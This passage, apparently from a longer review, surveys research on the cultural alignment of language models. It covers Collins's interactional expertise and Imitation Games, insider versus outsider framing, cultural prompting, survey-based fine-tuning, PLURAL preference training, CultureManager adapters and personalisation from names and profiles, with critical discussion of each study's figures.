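Kommers and colleagues write about what a hospital or a platform can perceive with a model's help, and they state that they are not concerned with making meaning legible within AI models. Their paper is therefore not evidence that a chatbot understood the Indonesian friend's family.

Part of the argument does carry over. Recognising a complaint in the remark about the brother takes much the same ability that the chatbot lacked in the family dispute, namely noticing what an older relative's absence might convey. But the hospital can tolerate more mistakes, because random misreadings matter less across thousands of comments and staff can reread the comments before changing anything. The friend, by contrast, received one answer to one question. A chatbot must also often guess at a situation from a few sentences, although it can ask questions, which a hospital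 reading old comments cannot.

The argument applies more directly to the companies that run chatbots. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, an essay on Henry Farrell's website, compares large models to markets and state bureaucracies, which also reorganise information so that many people can coordinate. A company with users in a hundred countries has a problem like that of Scott's state. It may know how many Indonesians clicked "thumbs down" but have little idea why. With users' permission, it could have a model label a sample of conversations, marking those where the chatbot gave advice about family matters without considering the family. This form of audit oversight would still depend on a model that can interpret culture, though that model need not be the chatbot itself.

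### Whether immersion in language is enough

Both the hospital and the chatbot company would rely on a model whose information about a culture comes almost entirely from text. The sociologist Harry Collins has studied the human version of this problem for decades. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, trace one source of their theory to his fieldwork among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves. Although Collins was not a physicist, by the late 1990s he was having technical discussions with them, and in 2000 he argued heatedly with the director of a major detector project about noise in the instruments. He called this ability interactional expertise, meaning fluency in the language of a practice without the ability to carry it out.

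According to the theory, a community's understanding of the world comes from both its language and its practices, but an individual can acquire that understanding through language alone. Collins and Evans illustrate this with a talking lion. Lions' knees do not bend as people's do, so a society of lions would have no word for chairs as people know them. But a lion cub that could talk and grew up among people would learn to speak about chairs as they do. If this is right, a language model's lack of a body does not by itself rule out cultural understanding.

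The strongest form of the theory holds that someone who has only the language could, in principle, become indistinguishable from a practitioner in any test that uses language alone. Collins tests this with the Imitation Game, in which members of a group put written questions to a real member and a pretender and try to tell them apart. He twice passed as a gravitational-wave physicist, as he recounts in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (Collins, 2024). Collins and Evans also ran games with blind people, expecting to find where the theory failed, and were surprised that they didn't. They still regard it as a conjecture, and think it needs to account for how some conditions present from birth affect early brain development.

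This theory is about as favourable to language models as a sociological theory could be, yet Collins doubts that the models meet its conditions. He and Evans use "language" to mean talk within a community, which carries a great deal of tacit knowledge. They also suspect that a person's grasp of this language would decay without regular contact with people who do the things they talk about.

Collins accepts that language models come closer to human socialisation than any earlier kind of AI. But a child learns to speak and acquires basic moral concepts in a family or small community before learning to read, whereas a model starts with written material. The family also restricts what the child hears, so the child gets a stable picture of what people around it believe. On the internet, a fringe view may have a huge following and look no different from a community's central values. Collins describes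 later training with human raters as an attempt to provide an upbringing after the fact, and he worries that the owners of AI companies decide what goes into it.

Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, give an example of what text may leave out. Many early builders of one type of gas laser worked from circuit diagrams and naturally put a heavy component on the bench, and their lasers did not work. Builders who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the component above the electrode. This kept a wire short, which turned out to be essential, but people could follow the habit without knowing why, and written explanations came later. Families and villages probably have many such habits, and a model trained on text could learn about one only after somebody had written it down.

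Collins and Thorne tested how models handle a situation that nobody has written about by setting a famous puzzle after an apocalypse. In the original, a contestant picks one of three boxes, knowing that one contains a car and the other two contain goats. The host opens another box, shows a goat and offers a switch. Switching wins the car two times in three, because the first choice finds it only one time in three. All 20 models the researchers tried in April 2025 still recommended switching in the new version. Fourteen people answered the same question, and the researchers kept the ten answers that gave reasons and did not get stuck on the original puzzle. All ten raised the possibility that a survivor would rather have a goat, in which case keeping the first box gives the contestant a two-in-three chance of winning one.

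The contrast is striking, but the experiment was small and the models are now old. The researchers had also just explained the original puzzle to the human participants, which may have encouraged them to look for a catch. The researchers expect later models to pass once people have discussed the new version in writing, and would attribute that success to the discussion. On that view, hardly any success on a published puzzle could count in a model's favour. One of their own observations also fits the theory poorly. Collins once told ChatGPT that the goats defecated on their way into the boxes, and it handled this version perfectly. He and Thorne say it remains a puzzle how ChatGPT did so.

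Neither paper rules out a socialised machine. Collins and Thorne think that models able to handle speech might learn from a community's conversation if their exposure were structured like a human upbringing. They also think it could be dangerous to feed models large amounts of uncontrolled speech.

### Imitation Games with language models

Researchers have run several tests of this type on language models, mostly to see whether people can tell a machine from a human. *Who are you?* (2026) summarises English-language games by Jones and Bergen in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73 per cent of the time when its instructions gave it a persona. The older GPT-4 reached 49.7 per cent at best, in a test where human participants scored 66 per cent.

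Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran the game in Finland, where they expected a model to fail. Much less Finnish text exists for training, and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the formal language. In earlier research, even second-generation Finnish Somalis found it hard to imitate majority Finns. In May 2026, 36 participants each put questions in Finnish to another participant and to ChatGPT 5.2, without knowing which was which. The model wrote its own instructions from the game description given to participants, and the researchers added only that its answers should be about as long as the human ones.

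The judges did no better than chance. Of their 36 final decisions, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The usual score for these games is right decisions minus wrong ones, divided by the total, so 1 means every judge was right and 0 is equivalent to guessing. The score here was (17 − 16) / 36, or about 0.03.

Language was the least reliable clue. In the 58 rounds where judges relied on it, the score was −0.35, so they would have done better to reverse their decisions. Many took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer, but the model could write it too. Judges who looked for memories, feelings or personal tastes scored 0.14, slightly better than chance.

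This result weakens the assumption that a model must be unconvincing in a language with relatively little text, but it doesn't show that the model understood Finnish culture. With only 36 games, the 95 per cent interval for the final score runs from about −0.3 to +0.36, and at the upper end judges would be right about two times in three. The judges were also looking for a human and could ask about whatever they liked, so a model could convince them in Finnish and still give poor advice about a Finnish inheritance.

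Smaller communities may be harder to imitate. Segersven and Henttonen report an earlier game with rock climbers in which a model used the slang and got the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. According to the theory of interactional expertise, somebody could learn to talk this way without climbing, but it would probably take many conversations with climbers that never reach the internet.

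Who wrote the text may also matter. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024) had GPT-4 and three other models answer as members of particular groups, then compared their answers with those of real members and of outsiders pretending to be members. On one set of questions, the models' answers for a person with impaired vision were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations than to the members' answers in 18 of 24 comparisons, as were 16 of 24 for a non-binary person and 23 of 24 for a White person. One proposed explanation is that outsiders remark on these identities more often than members do. Blind people in Collins's games had spent their lives among sighted people talking to each other, whereas a model that imitates a blind person may draw on what sighted people have written about blindness.

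### Writing as an insider or an outsider

In *InsideOut*, Wan, Chen and Chang (2025) looked for a similar problem in texts about countries. They gave five models, including GPT-4o, 4,000 prompts to write the script of an interview between a reporter and a local person in one of ten countries, without specifying where the reporter came from. Another language model then judged whether the reporter's language suggested an outsider to the interviewee's culture.

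On average, the reporter sounded like an outsider in about 11 per cent of the scripts set in the United States. The figure was 73 to 94 per cent for Papua New Guinea, depending on the model, and 19 to 51 per cent for India. Words such as "inclusion" and "individualism" were typical of the American scripts, "piety" and "lantern" of the Chinese ones, and "tribes" and "headdresses" of those from Papua New Guinea.

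The individual percentages call for caution because the judging model agreed only moderately with two student annotators, and the tested models were a 2024 version of GPT-4o and four small open-weight models. An outsider's approach is also not always a fault, since a reporter may explain a custom for foreign readers. But the prompts differed only in the country and the interviewee's details, so the large gap suggests that the models defaulted to an American perspective on other countries.

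Wan and colleagues first tried to reduce the gap by giving ChatGPT relevant material from Wikipedia or Reddit. In preliminary tests this did not help, which fits Collins's view that information cannot simply replace socialisation. They had more success when they gave the models rules for fair interviewing and had them criticise and rewrite their own scripts. The most elaborate version of this procedure cut the gap between the United States and the other countries by more than three-quarters for GPT-4o. It did so in an unexpected way:

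| Setting of the interview | Outsider scripts before | Outsider scripts after |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0% | 80% |
| India | 41% | 89% |
| China | 43% | 94% |
| Papua New Guinea | 81% | 98% |

The procedure made GPT-4o sound like an outsider almost everywhere, including the United States. Wan and colleagues consider this fairer because they define fairness as taking a consistent stance towards all cultures, and in their instructions they treated an insider's stance as something to correct. That rule may be reasonable for a reporter, but it would have been little help to the Indonesian friend, who needed advice from somebody who knew how families like his settle disputes.

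### Partial views and hidden standards

The scholar of science Donna Haraway argues that all knowledge is partial and depends on a particular body, place and history, so even a consistent outsider is not neutral. She concludes that scientists who present their view as objective impose it on others without admitting it. Kommers and colleagues acknowledge that, by this argument, their proposal could become a powerful way to impose one outlook on many cultures. They also warn that an institution might claim to have escaped rigid standards while still applying a single cultural standard, which fluent descriptions would make harder to detect.

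They treat these as risks for future research and don't fully answer them. Their demand that a system preserve conflicting interpretations partly answers Haraway, and comparing the system with human coders could expose a hidden standard. Both safeguards depend on who takes part. If the hospital's coders all came from educated families in Jakarta, they and the model might misread a comment from a village in Flores in the same way. The hospital could reduce this risk by recording who made each interpretation and letting patients dispute it.

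The physicist and philosopher Karen Barad argues that making something legible changes it, which is a different problem and one that more varied coders would not remove. A recommender system that measures preferences also creates the categories in which people can express them. In the invented hospital, managers might start ranking wards by how often they left families out. Nurses would then have a reason to call the eldest brother every time, even when a patient wanted to keep the illness private. Kommers and colleagues accept that measuring meaning affects it, and ask that systems adapt as meanings change. Adapting the code would help the hospital describe the new situation, but it would not restore the privacy the patient had already lost.

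The researchers point out that success could also be dangerous, because a government might use the method to interpret personal writing in bulk and find dissenters. They answer the objection that powerful institutions would probably not use such tools well by arguing that political solutions first need technical ones to support them. That is a reason to develop the method, but a hospital would still need a reason to listen to what its patients wrote.

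## Training and prompting one model for many cultures

Most engineers who work on cultural alignment try to make a model answer as people in a particular country would, or as those people would like to be answered. This aim is narrower than that of a hospital that needs a model to interpret what its patients mean. Engineers can pursue it without settling whether the model understands anything.

Their case depends on cultural differences following regular patterns. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, gave a simple statistical classifier the survey answers of 500 people from India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. The classifier correctly identified a person's country from their answers about values 89 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. A language model is far more powerful, so it should be able to learn the same patterns and many subtler ones.

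One model can also hold many patterns. The same parameters already produce Finnish or Tamil, legal prose or jokes, depending on what the user writes. On this view, the Indonesian friend got individualist advice because nothing in the model's training or instructions favoured an Indonesian answer. A developer who corrects this once corrects it for every user in Indonesia, more people than family counsellors could ever reach.

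Developers have four main ways to attempt the correction:

| Method | What the developer supplies | What the model learns from | Cost of one more culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural prompting | A sentence naming the country | Nothing new, since its parameters stay the same | Writing the sentence |
| Fine-tuning on survey answers | Questions and answers from a national survey | The answer it should have given | A short training run, if a survey exists |
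| Preference training by country | Pairs of replies, with a record of which one people there prefer | The difference between the two replies | Thousands of comparisons |
| Separate modules with a router | A training set for each culture | Examples from one culture at a time | One small module and the data for it |

### Cultural prompting

A model given a cultural prompt can draw only on what its training text contained about the country. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested how much the wording of the prompt matters. They put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to four models, for 13 combinations of language and country. Each model answered the question alone in the local language, then with the statement "I am from Jordan" (or another country), then with an instruction to answer as if it came from Jordan.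 Finally, they asked it how someone from Jordan would answer.

They scored each answer by its distance from the answers of real respondents. For example, on a question with four options from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", evenly spaced between 0 and 1, half of a country's respondents might strongly agree and half agree. A model that answers "disagree" is two steps from the first group and one step from the second, an average of 1.5 steps out of a possible three, or 0.5. If the prompt changes the answer to "agree", the distance falls to 0.17, a gain of 0.33. They always measured gains from the model's answer to the plain question in English. A negative gain means that the prompt moved the model away from the country's answers.

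| Average gain | Local language only | "I am from…" | "Answer as if you are from…" | "How would someone from… answer?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking for a forecast worked best for every model except Claude, for which the wording made little difference once the prompt named a country. It reduced GPT-5.4's average distance from 0.343 to 0.270, about a fifth. Gemini improved slightly more, but it gave a usable answer to only 79 per cent of the forecasting questions.

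The gains depended heavily on the country:

| Gain from asking for a forecast | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt, Jordan and Morocco (average) | 0.114 | 0.088 |
| India | 0.093 | 0.042 |
| Russia | 0.081 | 0.032 |
| United States | 0.025 | −0.012 |
| Canada (in French) | 0.018 | −0.030 |
| Great Britain | 0.010 | −0.020 |

The models improved most for countries whose survey answers are furthest from English-speaking norms, especially on religion. They had trouble with small adjustments and with questions about trust in institutions. GPT-5.4 predicted far more trust than Indians report and missed the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents report. Wedgwood and colleagues conclude that the models can retrieve a coarse but directionally useful picture of a country. That may be enough to predict that Jordanians value religion, but it would be a poor basis for advice to one Jordanian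 family.

The prompt that worked best is also unlike what users normally write. They may mention where they live, but that information improved GPT-5.4's result by only 0.007. The model evidently had knowledge about these countries that it did not use when told only where a user was from, much as the chatbots could define *malu* without applying it. The researchers leave open whether a model should change its answer when it learns the user's country. A person who asks a chatbot for its opinion may not want to hear what most of their compatriots think.

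### Fine-tuning on survey answers

If a model has knowledge of a culture but doesn't use it, a developer can try to make the local answer its default by fine-tuning, which continues the model's training on a small set of chosen examples. In *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe fine-tuning on survey data, which they compared with their own system. They rewrote 50 questions from the World Values Survey as instructions. One asks for a number from 1 to 4 to show agreement that making one's parents proud has been a main goal in life. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make a given country's survey answers more probable.

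They tested the method on Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. The model had to detect hate speech or offensive language in Arabic, racism or threats in Bengali, gender bias or spam in Chinese, stereotypes or hostile stances in Spanish, and abuse or spam in Turkish. These tasks have little to do with surveys. The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of offending texts that the model flags with the share of flagged texts that are in fact offending. A perfect score is 100.

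| Average of two tasks | Before training | Trained on one country's survey | Trained on all five surveys together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 31.0 | 43.0 | 37.6 |
| Bengali | 48.2 | 49.2 | 48.3 |
| Chinese | 30.0 | 23.0 | 23.6 |
| Spanish | 48.4 | 49.8 | 45.4 |
| Turkish | 44.1 | 52.6 | 44.5 |

Training on survey data improved performance in Arabic and Turkish, made little difference in Bengali and Spanish, and reduced it in Chinese. Zhang and colleagues attribute the uneven results to a gap between broad values and particular tasks. Teaching a model how important family is to people in China, for example, does not teach it to recognise a sexist remark in Chinese.

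In four of the five languages, the model did worse after training on all the surveys than after training on one, probably because the same question had different correct answers in different surveys. This seems to count against the idea that one set of parameters can hold many cultures. But when the researchers used an enlarged version of the survey data, the combined training did better than single-country training in Arabic, Bengali and Chinese, so training on many cultures together can cause interference but doesn't always.

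### Training on preferences from each country

Chatbot users want advice, and preference data are closer to this than survey answers are, because they contain whole replies rather than short, fixed responses. Separating the data by country also means that raters from elsewhere can't outvote the Indonesians in the earlier example, who wanted an elder to mediate.

Few such datasets exist. The well-known PRISM dataset has raters in 75 countries, but Agarwal and colleagues count only nine from India, nine from Japan, one from Brazil and none from Zimbabwe. The 2025 Community Alignment dataset is more balanced. Agarwal and colleagues report that it has about 3,500 raters in five countries, and that the project asked them to talk to a model about something that mattered to them or represented their values.

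For PLURAL, Agarwal and colleagues tried to get past the shortage of raters by turning an existing survey into preference data. They began with the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with a European one and covers 156,658 people in 92 countries and territories. They proceeded as follows:

1. They arranged the survey questions in 59 groups and kept the 41 that concern how people ought to live, such as whether family should come before leisure. They dropped questions about facts and habits.
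2. They sampled 100 people from each of 20 countries, matching the national mix of sex, age and education.
3. For each person and question group, a language model received the person's background and answers. It wrote five requests for advice that such a person might make, each with a reply the person would probably prefer and one the person would probably reject.
4. A further instruction had a model expand these replies into the longer form that chatbots use.

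The researchers report producing roughly 500,000 examples, all in English. They checked 50 by hand and found that 98 per cent were faithful to the person's survey answers. Some examples contained details that an insider would immediately recognise as wrong, such as a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal.

They then trained a separate version of Llama 3.1 for each of five countries with direct preference optimisation, or DPO. This method does without the reward model described earlier and uses the change in the language model's own probabilities as the score. For a reply y to a prompt x, the score is

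s(y) = β × ln( P_new(y | x) / P_old(y | x) )

Here P_old is the probability of the reply before this training, P_new is its probability now, and β is a constant that the developer chooses. Training makes the following loss as small as possible, on average, over all the examples:

loss = −ln( 1 / (1 + e^−(s(preferred) − s(rejected))) )

The fraction inside the logarithm is the earlier formula for the probability that a rater prefers one answer to another. Before training, neither answer's probability has changed, so both scores are 0, the fraction is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training makes "ask an elder to mediate" ten times as probable as before and "set boundaries" a tenth as probable, then with β at 0.1, the value used for PLURAL, the scores become 0.23 and −0.23. The fraction rises to 0.61 and the loss falls to 0.49. Culture enters the formula only through the choice of examples.

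To avoid testing the models on the survey they had learnt from, Agarwal and colleagues used GLOBE, a study of more than 17,000 middle managers in 62 societies. GLOBE rates each society on nine scales, such as how far people accept unequal power. The models answered 900 everyday dilemmas, and a machine judge scored each answer from 1 to 7. The researchers then measured how far these scores were, on average, from the country's GLOBE scores.

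This distance fell in all five countries. The smallest reduction was 15.7 per cent, in Japan, and the largest was 27.7 per cent, in India, where the distance went from 1.30 points to 0.94. Telling the untrained model the user's country reduced the distance by at most 6.3 per cent. Training on the Community Alignment data helped moderately in India but not in Brazil, although it had more examples than PLURAL for both countries. The survey answers themselves also mattered, since Indian examples generated from invented personas instead of real respondents reduced the distance by 7.0 per cent, compared with 18.1 per cent for the same number of PLURAL examples.

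People from three of the countries also compared replies from the PLURAL model and the untrained one, without knowing which was which, and chose the reply more typical of their country. Their estimated chance of picking the PLURAL model was 72 per cent in India, 71 per cent in Japan and 58 per cent in Brazil, though the Brazilian figure could be due to chance. One Indian participant liked a reply about a family reunion that suggested a WhatsApp group, while the other model suggested a recurring date.

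This is better evidence than a machine score, but it comes from favourable conditions. The researchers picked the 36 dilemmas where the two models' machine scores differed most. They also asked which reply was more typical, and a typical reply may still be bad advice. The Indian and Brazilian participants were mostly men under 40.

The improvement looks less specific to each country when the trained models are compared with one another. The GLOBE profiles of the five countries are on average 0.494 points apart, but the five trained models were only 0.089 points apart, so they kept about 18 per cent of the variation. If the original model was wrong about all five countries in much the same way, one shared correction would bring it closer to each of them. Scoring the Indian model against Japan's profile would help show how much of its gain is specific to India. Training on only the preferred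 replies preserved up to 30 per cent of the variation, so the choice of DPO accounts for part of the loss.

The method also reproduces whatever the respondents believed. If a respondent thought men had a stronger right to jobs than women, the dataset contains advice arguing for that view. Agarwal and colleagues leave it to others to decide what a developer should do with such examples. Their models' scores hardly changed on the GLOBE scale for equality between men and women, and they suggest that the model's existing safety training may have limited the change.

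### A separate module for each culture

If cultures interfere with each other inside one set of parameters, a developer can store them apart. Zhang and colleagues did this in CultureManager, which also writes its own training data for the task at hand:

1. The developer names the cultures and tasks and supplies some unlabelled examples of each task.
2. GPT-4o writes search queries, such as one about the effect of traditional Chinese values on how people see gender.
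3. A search program retrieves web pages through Google, and GPT-4o summarises them.
4. GPT-4o turns the summaries into labelled examples in the format of the task, about 1,000 for each culture.
5. For each culture, the developer trains an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that attaches to the model while the original parameters stay fixed.
6. When a text arrives, a router chooses the adapter. The router is the same language model with an instruction to name the culture that best fits the text, or to reply "Others", in which case no adapter is used.

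The router chose correctly more than 95 per cent of the time on most tasks, though less often on spam. With the small Llama model, CultureManager had the highest average in four of the five languages and came a close second in Spanish. The researchers also tried a version of Llama with 70 billion parameters on two of the languages:

| Average F1 score | Arabic, 8B model | Arabic, 70B model | Bengali, 8B model | Bengali, 70B model |
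|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cultural method | 31.0 | 65.1 | 48.2 | 33.0 |
| Cultural prompting | 56.3 | 67.2 | 49.3 | 18.2 |
| CultureManager | 57.2 | 67.6 | 51.5 | 50.7 |

For Arabic, the larger model was already much better than the smaller one, and CultureManager added only 2.5 points. Prompting alone achieved most of that gain. In Bengali, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, and prompting reduced its score to 18.2. The entire drop came from one task, detecting threats, where the prompted model scored 0 because it did not correctly flag any. Its score for racism rose slightly. CultureManager raised the larger model's Bengali average from 33.0 to 50.7, but that only brought it level with the smaller model.

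These results support using separate modules to sort texts, where the language usually identifies the culture. Routing would be harder in conversation, because a Nigerian who asks about a family dispute in standard English may give no sign of their culture. *Whispers of Many Shores* (Feng, Chan and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by having the router also use a profile of the user, then combining the replies of several cultural "experts". The paper reports a rise in its alignment score from 0.208 to 0.820. However, that score measures only whether the chosen experts come from the relevant regions, so a system could reach the maximum and still give bad advice.

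### Comparison with larger general models

The Arabic results raise the possibility that better general models will make special cultural training unnecessary. *AlignCultura* (Kashyap, Dras and Naseem, 2026) offers some evidence on this. The researchers assembled 1,500 English prompts about cultural matters and had machine judges rate models' replies for helpfulness, honesty and harm. Their average score combines the three ratings and has a maximum of about 67. CultureLLM and CulturePark have had cultural training, while the other models tested have had none beyond what their developers gave them.

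| Model | Average | Replies with at least one cultural fault |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 43.5 | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 44.5 | 52.7% |
| CultureLLM | 48.1 | 41.2% |
| CulturePark | 49.1 | 36.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.1 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | 50.3 | – |

Cultural training clearly helped the small models, reducing both stereotypes and replies that apply one community's norms to another. But two commercial models without this training did as well or better, and one of them, Claude 3 Opus, dates from 2024. Even with CulturePark, more than a third of replies contained a cultural fault.

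The dataset limits what these figures can show about culture. More than half of the prompts fall into two categories about festivals, while opera and musical instruments have one prompt each. A language model wrote the reference replies and another approved them, so no cultural insider helped decide which replies were good.

Results improved with model size in Arabic but not in Bengali, so a larger model doesn't guarantee improvement. Size probably helps most where training text is already plentiful, which would explain the difference, but this is a guess based on only two languages and one family of models.

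### Closeness to survey answers as a measure

Researchers most often judge cultural alignment by how closely a model's answers match those in the World Values Survey. The survey uses representative samples and trained interviewers, and anyone can use it to compare many countries on the same questions. But when researchers use it to measure a model, the results depend on how they ask the questions.

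In the forecasting study, when the prompt stated that the user came from a particular country, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was on average the closest of the four models to the survey, at a distance of 0.292, and GPT-5.4 was the furthest away, at 0.336. When the prompt asked for a forecast, GPT-5.4 was the closest, at 0.270, and Claude was the furthest, at 0.293. A company choosing a model for its cultural alignment could have picked either one, depending on a single sentence in the test. The models did not all answer exactly the same questions, since some refused more often, but the reversal is so complete that a ranking of this kind doesn't mean much on its own.

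The answer format also matters. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (Bagheri Nezhad, 2026), a review of more than 50 papers, cites research in which open-ended questions led to different conclusions from multiple-choice ones. A fixed list of options can't capture partial knowledge or a second answer that local people would accept. Bagheri Nezhad also points out that a survey reduces culture to the dimensions its designers chose to ask about.

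A single answer cannot represent a divided country either. In the earlier example, half of the respondents strongly agreed and half agreed, so no answer could come closer than 0.17. The best possible answer scores worse the more people in a country disagree with each other.

Finally, a survey records what people believe, not what advice they would welcome. An Indonesian who tells an interviewer that children should make their parents proud might still be offended if a chatbot assumed they held that view. Training and testing a model on the same survey mainly shows that the model can learn the survey. Agarwal and colleagues avoided this problem by testing on GLOBE, though its averages of managers' answers are also national profiles.

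### Story morals as an open-ended test

A newer kind of test asks open-ended questions with no correct answer. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) asked people and models what lesson a story teaches. They machine-translated plot summaries of 14 novels, one from each of 14 countries, into all 14 corresponding languages, producing 196 texts. For each text, three people who knew the language and lived in the region wrote a moral, 588 in all. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and five smaller models also wrote morals and were told to answer as a native speaker from the relevant country.

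Wu and Piper then used software to score how similar the morals were in meaning. Morals written by GPT-4o and Gemini resembled a human reader's more closely than the morals of two readers with the same language resembled each other. But the models wrote much the same moral in every language. For one story, "justice" appeared in GPT-4o's moral in 12 of the 14 languages. For a Korean novel, GPT-4o's Hungarian and Japanese morals both praised self-sacrifice, whereas a Dutch reader wrote, "Fate always finds you."

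Wu and Piper conclude that the models flatten cultural differences, but the human morals make that difficult to prove. Morals by two people with different languages had an average similarity of 0.42, and those by two people with the same language scored only 0.011 higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Nearly all the variation was therefore between individuals. For each story, 42 different people wrote the human morals, while each model wrote all 14 of its own, and a single person who did the same would probably repeat themselves. The experiment shows convincingly that one model's morals vary less than those of a group of people, but it is weaker evidence that the missing variety is cultural.

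In more than 2,100 choices between pairs of morals, readers from the same 14 backgrounds consistently preferred GPT-4o's to those written by humans. When humans had written both morals, readers slightly favoured the one from their own culture. The models' morals mostly expressed values that are popular nearly everywhere, such as kindness and security, and seldom touched on power or pleasure, which cultures differ on more.

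A moral that appeals to everyone may be appropriate for one reader, but training a model on such choices creates a problem. If raters in every country prefer the same agreeable answer, preference data from 14 countries will teach the model that same answer. Even with carefully collected data, a developer could end up with a model that is popular in every country but not adapted to any particular culture.

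### Where data are scarce

Training methods have produced measurable gains, mostly in small models and for countries with national surveys and a lot of online text. Even Bengali, the most difficult case in the CultureManager experiments, has more than 200 million speakers. None of these experiments covers a community that speaks one of the thousands of languages with far less written material.

Prompting is unlikely to help such communities much, because it can only bring out what the model has already learnt. In a test of factual knowledge about five countries, the prompt Zhang and colleagues used lowered a small Qwen model's scores for China, Germany, Spain and Turkey. Since a prompt can lower accuracy even for a country as well documented as Germany, prompting is not a reliable method for a people whose customs hardly appear in the training text.

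Survey-based training depends on which populations have been surveyed. The Integrated Values Survey covers 92 countries and territories, but it does not cover the peoples within them as well. With only 100 respondents per country, PLURAL can teach a model very little about how a small minority differs from its neighbours.

Web searches can supply examples without a survey, but only from what somebody has already published. In the interview scripts described earlier, models often wrote about Papua New Guinea from an outsider's perspective, and training examples that a model derives from the web could easily have the same fault. Zhang and colleagues did not have people check their examples. They consider this a deliberate trade-off, since human review would make the method slower and harder to scale.

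Developers also have to test whether the training worked, which can be difficult. Agarwal and colleagues trained models for Malaysia and Zimbabwe but could not find enough people there on their recruitment platform to judge the results. Rich countries have this problem too. Bagheri Nezhad cites a project on Danish culture in which machine-translated test data proved inadequate and data from native speakers made the evaluation more useful.

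Although adapters are small, some cultures therefore take much more work to add than others. For Turkey or Brazil, a developer can train on existing surveys and web pages using a single powerful chip. For a community without such surveys or web pages, somebody must first ask its members what a good answer would be.

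## Adapting to the person instead of the nation

A chatbot could ask each user who belongs to the family, what the quarrel is about and what the user hopes for, and it might then not need a general picture of Indonesia at all. This is the appeal of personalisation, which means adapting answers to a user based on what that user has said or done. Its supporters can accept that meaning depends on the particular case, because software can handle millions of cases at once. Developers would not need a list of cultures, and nobody would have to decide where one culture ends and another begins.

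### How a system learns about a user

A chatbot can use details the user gives in the question, ask for more, remember earlier conversations, or infer a profile from clues such as a name or writing style. The methods that require the least effort from users also give them the least control.

| Method | What the user does | What the user gives up | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated context | Describes the situation | Only what they choose to write | People leave out what seems obvious to them |
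| Clarifying questions | Answers questions before getting advice | More detail than they planned to give | The chatbot asks about the wrong things |
| Memory | Nothing new | A lasting record held by a company | An old quarrel affects later advice |
| Inferred profile | Nothing | Conclusions they may never see or correct | The guess is wrong or relies on a stereotype |

When someone describes a family dispute to a chatbot, other people also lose some privacy. The Indonesian friend could hardly explain his quarrel without describing his relatives' money, health or marriages, and a chatbot with a memory might keep those details.

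Stating a little context can change a model's answer. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o answered "orange" when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but "green" when the question mentioned Japan.

Models are much less reliable when they have to draw the connection themselves. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) tested this with units of measurement, which are far simpler than family life, in 3,672 conversations with imagined users from ten countries. For example, if a user mentions buying a thermometer at Fnac.com, a French shop, and then asks what temperature a picture shows, the model should answer in Celsius.

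With one clue, the best model from each developer named the right country about 80 per cent of the time, and with two clues almost always. The same models still often answered in the wrong units. Stating the country narrowed the gap for every model except Llama. The larger models mostly closed it when instructed to work out the user's background before answering, but the smaller ones still fell short.

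This is the same fault that the *malu* test exposed, but here it is easy to measure and, for large models, easy to correct. The correction works because France has one official unit of temperature. But France has no official way to settle a quarrel between brothers, so correctly identifying a user as French gives a chatbot little of what it needs to advise on one.

### Guessing a culture from a name

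A chatbot may already have the user's name from a CV, an earlier message or its own memory. In *Presumed Cultural Identity*, Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025) put 900 names from 30 cultures into prompts and examined how the replies changed. Korean, Russian and Indian names led to strong assumptions about the user's culture, while Irish, Brazilian and Philippine names had little effect. Philippine names may have had little effect because many Filipinos have Spanish surnames, which they share with people on several continents.

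These guesses can easily be wrong for migrants and people from mixed families. A woman with a Korean name may have lived in Chicago all her life, and a Javanese Muslim may be called Wisnu, after a Hindu god. The unevenness is also a problem, since a Korean user may get unwanted cultural advice while a Filipino user who would welcome it gets none.

Names can also affect how a model ranks people. *Name of Thrones* found that models gave East and Southeast Asian students a higher status if they had Western first names, and that the effect was greatest for girls. A student could get a different assessment depending on whether she used her passport name or an English nickname. But results for names may not hold for other clues. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that conclusions can differ depending on how researchers reveal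 a user's background to the model.

### How far a profile predicts a person's choices

Even an accurate profile may poorly predict what somebody wants in a particular case. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, recruited more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore for a dataset called Re3Culture. The participants filled in questionnaires about their values and answered questions about realistic situations that they had already judged important in their culture.

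The researchers measured how closely smaller groups matched the full set of participants from one country. As one would expect, random samples matched better than groups of a single age, gender, region or ethnicity. On one values questionnaire, demographic groups within a country differed by 0.306 on average, compared with 0.354 between countries. A profile that contains only the user's country therefore misses almost as much variation as it captures.

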